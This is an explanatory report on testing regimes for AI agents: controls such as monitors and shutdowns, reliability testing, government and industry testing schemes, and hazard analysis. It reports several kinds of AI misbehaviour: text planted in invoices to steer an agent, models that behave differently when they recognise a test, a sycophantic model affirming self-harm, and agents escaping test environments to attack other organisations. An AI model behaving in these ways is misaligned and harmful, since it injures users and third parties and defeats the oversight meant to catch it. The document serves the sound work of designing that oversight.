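# Safety protocols, fail-safe controls and reliability testing for AI systems: what a standard testing regime would need to cover

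## What a testing regime has to establish

A testing regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules, tests, testers and consequences that companies and governments use to decide whether developers may train an AI system further, release it or keep it in use. Aviation, railways and nuclear power have had such regimes for decades. Their engineers work to numerical limits on how often a part may fail, and they follow protocols, which are written procedures that different people can carry out with comparable results. AI has many tests but few agreed limits. The developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, do much of the testing themselves, largely voluntarily.

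The gap is more pressing for agents, AI systems that take actions through tools, such as sending payments or running code, rather than only answering. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research published before December 2025, notes that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent fails (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Someone can catch a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent can send a wrong payment before anyone has checked it.

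### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, compares it with the original order and sends a payment instruction to the bank. It sends 100,000 instructions a year, or about 400 every working day, which is more than the accounts staff could check carefully.

The company has therefore put three controls around the agent. A control is any measure that prevents, limits or stops harm from an AI system. A spending limit, written in ordinary code outside the model, rejects any instruction above a set amount. A monitor, which may be a person, a simple program or a second AI model, watches what the agent reads and does, and can raise an alarm or block a payment. An emergency shutdown, which the press calls a kill switch, halts the agent everywhere it runs under the company's authority.

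The agent could still misread an amount, pay the same invoice twice or pay a supplier that does not exist. A fraudster might plant text in an invoice that steers the agent away from its instructions. The controls also have weaknesses. The spending limit caps each payment but doesn't stop a long run of small wrong ones. The monitor may miss a bad payment, or raise so many false alarms that staff stop looking at them. The shutdown may halt the agent but leave payment instructions waiting in the bank's queue. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, one weakness may disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Bengio and colleagues warn of correlated failures among agents that share a base model, though they add that evidence from systems in real use is still limited.

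### Three questions that people run together

A manager who asks whether an AI agent is safe is asking what it can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its controls work when needed. Researchers call the first its capabilities and the second its propensities. Outside evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) use a similar division, in which some evaluations measure capability, some look for problematic behaviour, and some assess a company's safety protocols. Assessing protocols does not fully answer the question about controls, because a company can have an excellent written procedure for shutting down its agent even if the shutdown does not work.

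Each question needs its own kind of test. A capability test measures the most an agent can do, so testers give it good tools and many attempts. A weaker trial would understate what the agent could do in the wrong hands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes one way to reduce this error, which is to use "helpful-only" versions of a model that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. In a tendency test, testers repeatedly give the agent ordinary work under ordinary instructions and count how often it does something it should not. In a control test, they create the condition the control is meant to handle, for example by submitting a payment above the limit or triggering the shutdown halfway through a batch, and record what happens.

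A good answer to one question can easily be mistaken for an answer to another. If the agent handles ten thousand ordinary test invoices without an error, the company has learned something about how it behaves on ordinary invoices but nothing about whether the shutdown works, because nobody tested it. The answers are still related. A monitor that catches every mistake of a weak agent may miss those of a stronger one, so testers can use the capability results to decide how demanding the control test has to be.

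### The engineering vocabulary

Verification means checking that a system or control meets its written specification. A lift's specification may require the brake to hold a car loaded with one tonne, so engineers load the car, cut the drive and see whether the brake holds. Validation means checking that the specification is right for its real-world purpose. A hospital lift can pass every brake test and still be too short for a bed. Casper and Mindermann summarise verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" The spending limit needs both. Code that rejects every payment above the limit passes verification, but the limit fails validation if the company's likely losses lie in small payments. Tests also need validation, because a tester can follow a procedure perfectly and measure something other than what was intended.

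Reliability is the probability that a system or control does what it should, under stated conditions, over a stated time or number of uses. A fire pump's reliability, for example, is the probability that it starts when the alarm sounds. Writers on AI often use the word more loosely. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. The engineering definition requires a more specific claim than "the payment monitor is reliable", which nobody can check. Such a claim might be that the monitor blocks at least 99 in every 100 payments to unapproved accounts, on invoices like last year's. Anyone with enough test invoices can check that.

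A fail-safe system enters a state that does no harm when something goes wrong. The classic example is the railway signal. In one common mechanical design, a wire or a motor holds the signal arm up to show "clear". If the wire snaps or the power fails, the arm drops under its own weight to "stop". The safe state is trains stopped at the signal. Safe states have drawbacks. A gas boiler closes its valve when the flame goes out, which prevents a gas leak but leaves the house cold. For the payment agent, the safe state is to send no payments and hold all pending ones, which leaves suppliers waiting for their money.

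A testing regime has to assess reliability and fail-safe design separately, because a system can have one without the other. A railway signal that fails every other week is unreliable, but if it always fails to "stop", it delays passengers without hurting anyone. A signal that works for fifty years and then shows "clear" on a blocked line was very reliable but not fail-safe.

### Why a learned system resists ordinary testing

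A pressure valve does one job, responds to a few quantities and wears out in ways that engineers have catalogued, so testers can open and close it thousands of times and expect the next cycle to resemble the last. Conventional software is harder to test, and large programs cannot be tested exhaustively. But someone has specified what each part should do, and reviewers can read the code and usually trace a fault to a specific place in it.

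Today's general-purpose models are built with deep learning. As Bengio and colleagues explain, such a model learns to accomplish tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions. What it learns is spread across billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. The training objective also only approximates what the developer wants. A developer who wants accurate and helpful answers may be optimising the model to predict the next word in a text. So when the payment agent pays the wrong supplier, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model or change its instructions and then test again, without knowing how far the repair extends to similar cases.

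The inputs to an AI system may have no natural boundary. A valve meets pressures between zero and some maximum, but a system that processes invoices can receive any layout, many languages, bad scans, notes in the margin, and a few invoices intended to deceive. Models can fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and no set of test invoices will include every kind that arrives the following year.

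Test results also vary by chance, because language models commonly pick each next word partly at random. An agent may process an invoice correctly once and get the same invoice wrong the next time. Because an agent takes many steps, a small early difference can lead to a different payment. A single successful trial is therefore weak evidence of reliability, and testers have to repeat the trial and report the success rate.

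Even a well-measured rate applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The system changes when the developer updates the model or the company rewrites the instructions or connects a new tool, and some agents carry information from one session to the next. Casper and Mindermann, in a companion report on agents, warn that an agent in operation may no longer behave as it did when it was approved. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a full system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result.

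Some frontier models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently because of it, which mechanical parts such as valves cannot do. Researchers call this trait evaluation awareness.

These difficulties affect some parts of the payment system more than others. The spending limit is a short piece of conventional code, and testers can examine it almost as they would a valve. For such parts, engineers may even use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. Casper and Mindermann say such proofs could cover the software around a model and the measures that contain it, but they judge strong assurances about a frontier model's own behaviour out of reach with current methods. That is a good reason to rely as much as possible on simple controls outside the model for safety. But simple controls can make only simple distinctions. The spending limit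 cannot distinguish a real supplier from a false one. A monitor might, but if the monitor is itself an AI model, every difficulty in this list applies to it too.

### From hazard to consequence

A testing regime for any system has to connect seven things. The first is a hazard, which is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, and the last is a consequence of the test result for the system or its operator. The table traces one hazard of the payment agent through all seven.

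| Link | What it has to supply | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | The agent can send money to accounts that nobody has approved |
| Requirement | A statement precise enough to fail | The monitor must block such payments, missing no more than a stated share |
| Control | The measure that should meet the requirement | The monitor, with its power to block |
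| Test | A procedure that calls on the control | Testers submit false invoices in a copy of the system that holds no real money |
| Evidence | Results that others can check | Counts of blocked and missed payments, with the exact versions and settings |
| Decision | A judgement against a limit fixed beforehand | A named person permits, restricts or refuses the agent's use |
| Consequence | An effect that follows from the decision | After a failure, staff approve every payment until a repaired monitor passes |

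Reading the table from the bottom up is a useful check on any proposed test. A test belongs in the regime only if some result would change the decision. It also needs a requirement to test against, because otherwise nobody can say what counts as passing.

Current practice is weak at several of these links. Requirements are hard to write for a system that can do almost anything. Casper and Mindermann give the example of chatbots that were trained to say things users approve of and learned to pander to users' opinions, so the training met its literal goal, but the goal was wrong. Evidence also often lacks the details others need to interpret it. Casper and Mindermann want evaluation reports to record the system's version, its environment, the task, the criteria for success, how hard the testers tried to draw out the behaviour, and the assumptions that link the observed behaviour to a risk.

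The decision about how much risk is acceptable may be the weakest part of a testing regime. Developers set that level themselves, and according to Bengio and colleagues, no established mechanism exists for checking their choice before a release. A company could carefully measure its monitor's misses and then declare any result acceptable.

### What present evaluation can and cannot show

Current tests are better at finding harmful behaviour than at ruling it out. Getting an agent to do something harmful once shows that it can happen, but if testers never manage it, the agent may be safe or they may not have looked in the right place. Casper and Mindermann describe the worst behaviour found in an assessment as only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. They report that in April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations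 failed to detect excessive sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with the user) in GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

Good scores are also a poor guide to behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their scores on benchmarks, the field's standardised tests, stayed close to those of more reliable versions.

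Even so, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that researches AI, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, sees "pretty strong evidence" that current systems are not gaming their tasks to serve some very long-term goal. That would be an important finding, but it is one researcher's judgement, and Mallen also says that results are very hard to extend beyond the settings tested.

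In mature safety-critical fields, a system often has to meet a quantified reliability threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. The payment company can still usefully measure how often its agent errs on a set of test invoices, but the result holds only for that version of the agent and for invoices like those in the set. To apply it to the next 100,000 payments, someone has to assume that the agent and the invoices will stay much the same, and be able to defend that assumption.

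## Who proposes the protocols, and what they would require

Companies, government institutes, legislatures and standards committees have all proposed schemes for testing frontier models, but they use the same terms for very different things. An "audit" may mean that outsiders run experiments on a model for weeks, or that someone confirms the developer has a written policy. The schemes can be compared by who writes the protocol, who runs the tests, at what stage of development or deployment they run them, what the tests examine, and what happens after a failure.

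Most of these schemes grew out of voluntary disclosure. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government asked developers to publish their safety policies and released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) alongside the request. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had published theirs by the time METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveyed the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each company wrote its own policy, and the policies rely on capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help someone develop a biological weapon.

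### Government testing by consent

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). US agencies now use the term "super intelligence" for AI. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026. It relies on developers' consent to test their models. The first agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, gave the centre access to major new models before and after release but no power to delay a release.

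In June 2026 President Trump added a second channel with Executive Order 14409. The order directs national security agencies to build a secret benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. A model that crosses the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

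The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, concedes that the government has good reason to classify some technical detail. But in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she points out that export-control rules have long combined secret assessment methods with public thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, so a company could look up the number and work out its obligations. Under the order, a developer can't predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review.

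The possible consequences of a bad result are equally unclear, because nobody has written them down. An executive order cannot by itself create new mandatory rules or penalties, so participation is voluntary. Yet De Mooy describes a summer in which the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week restricted rollout. She thinks the companies probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

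One proposed fix would leave the final decision with the agencies but add a separate assessor. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and government contracts. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The extra step would take time, and the assessors would still get much of their income from the government whose judgement they were checking.

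Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more of a public record. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, but they stress that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. This weakness became clear in autumn 2026, when reports appeared that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

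In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, the AI Security Institute offers to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but it doesn't ask for compulsory rules. It considers the need pressing because some risks now arise during development, before there is a finished model to test. Ten members of an international network of such institutes, including those of the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, are making a similar effort. The network completed its first guidance on evaluation in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared guidance could make two institutes' results comparable, though it wouldn't oblige a developer to give either one access.

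### Laws already passed

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest binding provisions on testing. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer of such a model must evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", test it by attacking it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not contain the standardised protocols, and most of them have not been written yet.

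A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills some of the gap. Independent experts drafted it, and developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories examine four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They evaluate the model throughout its life and report to the European Commission's AI Office when they release it. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they have searched and found nobody qualified. But the developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable, which is the weakness Bengio and colleagues identified in current practice. The Commission can run its own evaluation, restrict or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

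The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Developers of those systems must test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed beforehand, which is close to what an aviation engineer would expect. However, developers usually choose the thresholds themselves and in most cases assess their own compliance. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

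California adopted a lighter approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. That bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have required outside safety audits and a shutdown mechanism for the largest models. Newsom then convened a group of researchers, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), became the basis for Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the law "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool.

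Under SB 53, large developers write and publish their own frameworks for assessing catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes such a risk as an incident involving at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion of theft or damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, which includes missing reports, false statements and departures from the developer's own framework. No provision penalises a developer because its model does badly in a test, and a developer with a modest framework has few commitments to break.

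The duty to report incidents is also narrow. CalMatters explains that it covers deaths, injuries and the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", so an agent that breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company may fall outside it. California is now trying to establish liability in court. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

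New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much like California's SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the state can seek civil penalties. Both laws let developers choose which tests to run.

SB 53 has a stronger rationale than its light duties suggest. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, describes a dilemma for lawmakers in which early rules may entrench bad policy, while delay may leave the public exposed. The law is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence. Companies disclose what they do and why, officials check the claims, and later laws can build on the results. This works only if someone checks the claims, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to give outside testers access.

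### The California report and the bills in Congress

Newsom moved towards compulsory testing in September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) commissioned recommendations from state agencies. The resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

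The report proposes dividing up work that developers now do alone. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards, and independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and use. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, and regulators would see the verifiers' unredacted findings, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, citing the Anadolu news agency). The state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

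CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists some proposed minimum duties that are specific enough for an outsider to check. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development, and report critical incidents within 48 hours. The state could also limit the use of AI to design new AI. These duties don't specify how often a control may fail, so the standards or the verifiers would presumably have to set that limit.

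The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Newsom wants Congress to adopt the plan, or at least to treat it as a minimum that states may exceed.

In Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would combine transparency duties, independent audits and security testing, while the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Democrats made large gains in the November elections, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects a strong standalone bill to struggle. It would need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential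 veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He thinks narrower measures, such as incident reporting and perhaps shutdown requirements, could attract majorities that large.

### Schemes run by the industry

The companies have meanwhile been planning a regulator of their own. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026, and in September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

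The founders originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, drawing on The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). They then hoped to launch the body without the government by the end of 2026 or early 2027. It does not appear to have launched by early December. Nobody has said what it could do to a member that failed a test.

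On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An external auditor would add oversight at a company that has none, but an auditor of internal controls may check only that the company follows its own procedures, which could be poor.

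The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are looser still. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The ten principles cover matters such as human accountability and prudence at the frontier, but contain no tests that could be run. They do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, as IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) notes.

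### Formal standards

Laws and industry schemes both tend to rely on formal standards, and the best-known AI standards cover management. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the two main international standards organisations, sets requirements for how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses its risks and reviews its own performance. ISO/IEC 23894 describes a process for managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42005 describes one for assessing impact. The payment company could earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with a monitor that misses one false invoice in five, if it had assessed the risk and followed its procedures.

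A few documents describe measurements. ISO/IEC TS 4213 explains how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. It would suit a monitor that sorts payments into genuine and suspect. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers using mathematical proof to assess how well a neural network withstands changes to its input. Neither document sets a pass mark for a safety control or deals with an agent that takes dozens of steps to complete a task.

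In Europe, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems. Once the EU has formally accepted a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, is a process document, while the planned standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity come closer to testing. The American committee for information technology standards, INCITS, prepares the US position in the ISO/IEC work.

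### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who writes the protocol | Who runs the tests | Stage | What the tests examine | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI agreements | CAISSI | CAISSI | Before and after release | Capabilities and security risks | No legal consequence |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA-led group, in secret | Government agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Cyber capabilities | Undefined |
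| UK AISI | AISI | AISI | Before release, by agreement | Capabilities, risks and safeguards | The developer decides |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer, guided by the Code of Practice | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Whole life of the model | Four named risks, plus any others the developer identifies | Fines, restriction or recall |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer | The developer; outsiders optional | Mainly before release | Catastrophic risks | Penalties for breaking the law's duties, but none for a poor test result |
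| California report (proposal) | The state sets standards; licensed verifiers write procedures | Licensed verifiers | Training, development and use | Safety, security and containment | State intervention, up to emergency shutdown |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | The authority | Unsettled; it would certify outside auditors | Before release | No published list | No published powers |
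| White House accord | Each company | The company and an external auditor | Unspecified | Internal controls | No legal consequence |

The last column varies most. Only the EU has a law in force that could compel the withdrawal of a dangerous model, and even there the developer initially sets the level of risk. In the American schemes now operating, the developer or the administration in office decides what effect a bad test result has.

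None of these schemes would clearly oblige the company with the invoice agent to test its payment monitor. Most address the developer of the underlying model and concentrate on catastrophes. Paying suppliers isn't among the EU's high-risk uses. A frontier model could pass every evaluation in the table and still pay a false invoice, because the spending limit, the monitor and the connection to the bank belong to the company that uses the model. The testing regime for such systems would have to come from somewhere else, such as the company's own auditors, bank or insurer.

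### Industry body, federal agency or licensed verifiers

Hardly anyone in this debate defends the present mixture as adequate. Most of the disagreement is over who should set and enforce a standard.

An industry body has expertise, because the developers employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models, and it can revise a protocol in weeks without waiting for a legislature. The planned AI authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokerage firms and can fine or expel them. But FINRA's authority depends on the state. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to it by law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and hears appeals. The AI authority would have neither compulsory membership nor federal oversight, so a company that disliked a ruling could presumably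 leave. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Stan also counts Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the critics.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours a statutory agency with the power to block a release. The agency could then stop a developer from releasing a model that failed its tests, even if the developer stood to lose billions of dollars. A statute could also require developers to provide the access that AISI can only request. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer cannot put a new airliner into service until the regulator has certified the design.

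Amodei's critics can point to the summer of 2026 as an example of how such power might work. When the government shut down Anthropic's models, every hospital, bank and university that had built on them learned that officials could cut off a critical supplier without published criteria. De Mooy would constrain the reviewer by requiring a maximum review period, a short list of possible decisions, written reasons and a right of appeal. If that period ended without a decision, the model would go on sale unless the government invoked a specific legal power.

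Under De Mooy's rule, a model would be released unless somebody had found a legal reason to stop it, whereas an airliner stays on the ground until its maker has shown that it is safe. Current tests are poor at ruling out harmful behaviour, so many reviews would probably end without a clear answer, and the model would then be released by default. The rule protects developers and their customers from arbitrary delay, but it also exposes the public to harms that weak tests miss.

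Under California's proposal, elected officials would decide what level of protection the public should have, and competing verifiers would work out how to test for it. The tests could then improve without a new law each time. But a verifier may go easy on a client that pays its fees. Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. In response to this problem, according to CalMatters, the report proposes that the state could revoke a verifier's licence and might assign evaluations itself instead of letting developers choose. Each state could also write its own standard. Newsom has suggested that Congress treat the plan as a minimum, but this would only partly solve the problem because any state could still set stricter rules.

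The three models could be combined. An industry body might write detailed procedures, licensed verifiers might carry them out, and an agency might decide what happens after a failure. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as summarised in Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), goes some way towards this by calling for outside evaluators with permanent access to the companies and common safety standards across those companies. A combined system would still face the question, raised in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026), of who chooses the watchdogs. If the developers choose them, the system has many of the weaknesses of an industry body.

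### The case against setting standards now

Some critics think it is too early to set a standard, regardless of who would be in charge. A standard based on today's tests could make a poor method a legal requirement and give companies a reason to stop looking for a better one. Thresholds based on computing power are an example. SB 1047 used 10²⁶ operations and the EU uses 10²⁵. The figure is easy to measure, and developers know it before training begins. But De Mooy points out that it means less as algorithms improve, that developers can arrange their training to stay below the threshold, and that further training that uses little computing power can change what a model does without crossing it. She would keep the number as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities and an authority to update the criteria.

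A law can reasonably set the aim of testing and leave the method open. SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025). But a law that asks only for "adequate" testing doesn't define what counts as failing. It seems safer to start by standardising the things least likely to go out of date, such as what a test report must contain, who may see it and how soon a company must report an incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes voluntary federal guidance on incidents from October 2026.

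A second complaint is that the protocols would burden small firms. SB 53 addresses this by applying most of its duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It is less clear whether the California report would cover small firms, because the governor's office promises "baseline standards for all AI developers", whereas the Anadolu account describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The report also proposes funding public computing resources with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, which would make each audit slightly more expensive. Exempting small firms carries a risk too, because a small team could adapt a powerful model that somebody else trained and remove its safeguards.

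The objection about incumbents applies mainly to the industry body. Competitors who agree on when and how to release products may break antitrust law, and Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption to let frontier companies coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He warned that it could look like "moat digging", meaning that leading firms would use safety standards to keep rivals out. If three large developers wrote the test that every newcomer must pass, they would have an obvious opportunity to do this. A state or federal standard would not need the exemption, although large companies lobby legislatures too.

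Government testing can also favour insiders. About 100 organisations have early access to frontier models under the process that developed around Executive Order 14409, with no published criteria for choosing them. De Mooy calls this "an industrial policy without accountability". Publishing criteria would be an easy remedy. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST do this, since it could list the capabilities a trusted partner needs without revealing anything about the classified tests.

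## Turning hazards into pass marks

None of the schemes in force sets a pass mark for the payment company's monitor, so the company has to work one out. Safety engineers routinely do this by naming the harm, tracing the hazards that could lead to it and stating the conditions in which the system will operate. They then decide how often they can tolerate the harm and how much each control must contribute to keeping it below that frequency. If they miss a hazard at the start, the final number will be misleading, however carefully they measure it.

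For the payment company, the harm is money sent to someone it doesn't owe. "Unsafe AI" would be too vague to work back from, and "a wrong payment" would be too broad because it would include an invoice paid two days early. Several hazards could lead to this harm, such as the agent paying an account nobody has approved or paying the same invoice twice. Inverting a hazard gives a first draft of a requirement. The first hazard becomes "the agent must not be able to pay unapproved accounts".

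### Two ways to look for hazards

A fault tree starts with the harm and works back through the failures that could cause it. The analyst joins failures with "and" where all of them must happen together, and with "or" where any one is enough. For a false payment to go out, the agent must issue a false instruction and the monitor must miss it, either by misjudging the invoice or by being offline. If the monitor misjudges 8 in every 1,000 false instructions and is offline for another 2, it misses 10 in every 1,000, or 1 in 100. A company that tested only the monitor's judgement would overlook the misses that happen while the monitor is offline, which are a fifth of the total.

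Fault trees are good for producing numbers and for finding any single part whose failure is enough to cause harm, but they include only failures. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using fault trees to study how a frontier developer might lose control of an AI coding agent it uses internally. They argue that the method assumes a clear triggering event and misses dangerous situations that arise from interactions between parts that have not failed.

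System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead of failures. Engineers use it in aviation, rail and the car industry. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out its four stages. First, the analyst lists the unacceptable losses and the hazards that could cause them. Second, the analyst maps who or what gives commands, to what, and what information comes back. Third, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. Last, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could come about.

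One command in the payment system is the monitor's instruction to hold a payment.

| How the command could be unsafe | For the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The monitor lets a false invoice through |
| Giving it causes harm | The monitor holds a genuine electricity payment and the supplier cuts off the power |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The monitor orders the hold after the bank has sent the money |
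| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The hold expires on Sunday, before anyone has looked at the invoice |

In the last case, no component failed. The monitor caught the false invoice, the payment queue released it after 48 hours as specified, and the staff returned on Monday as usual. A fault tree built from component failures would probably omit this case. The remedy is to require, without specifying a failure rate, that a hold last until a named person releases the payment.

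Carlucci and colleagues found similar gaps when they applied STPA and two related methods to a typical frontier developer, reconstructed from public documents. They questioned whether a monitor with a 30-minute delay could keep up with a fast-moving agent. They also found that the published frameworks named someone who could widen a model's deployment, but nobody with matching authority to narrow it. They acknowledge that the companies may well have such a person, but outsiders cannot check.

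STPA depends heavily on judgement, and two analysts would probably list different hazards. It can still be worth the effort. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Frontier developers mention workshops and expert discussions in their safety frameworks but describe no systematic method of finding hazards. The payment company would do best to use STPA to find what could go wrong and a fault tree to calculate how often it would happen.

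### Operating conditions and tolerable frequency

The company can borrow the car industry's approach to stating operating conditions. The industry's specification for AI components, ISO/PAS 8800, recommends defining the inputs a component will receive before deriving its safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses the example of a module that detects whether a self-driving car is still inside the area where it may drive itself. The payment company could specify typed invoices in English or French from suppliers already on file, at no more than 500 a day. It would then need a similar check to send any invoice outside those conditions to the staff.

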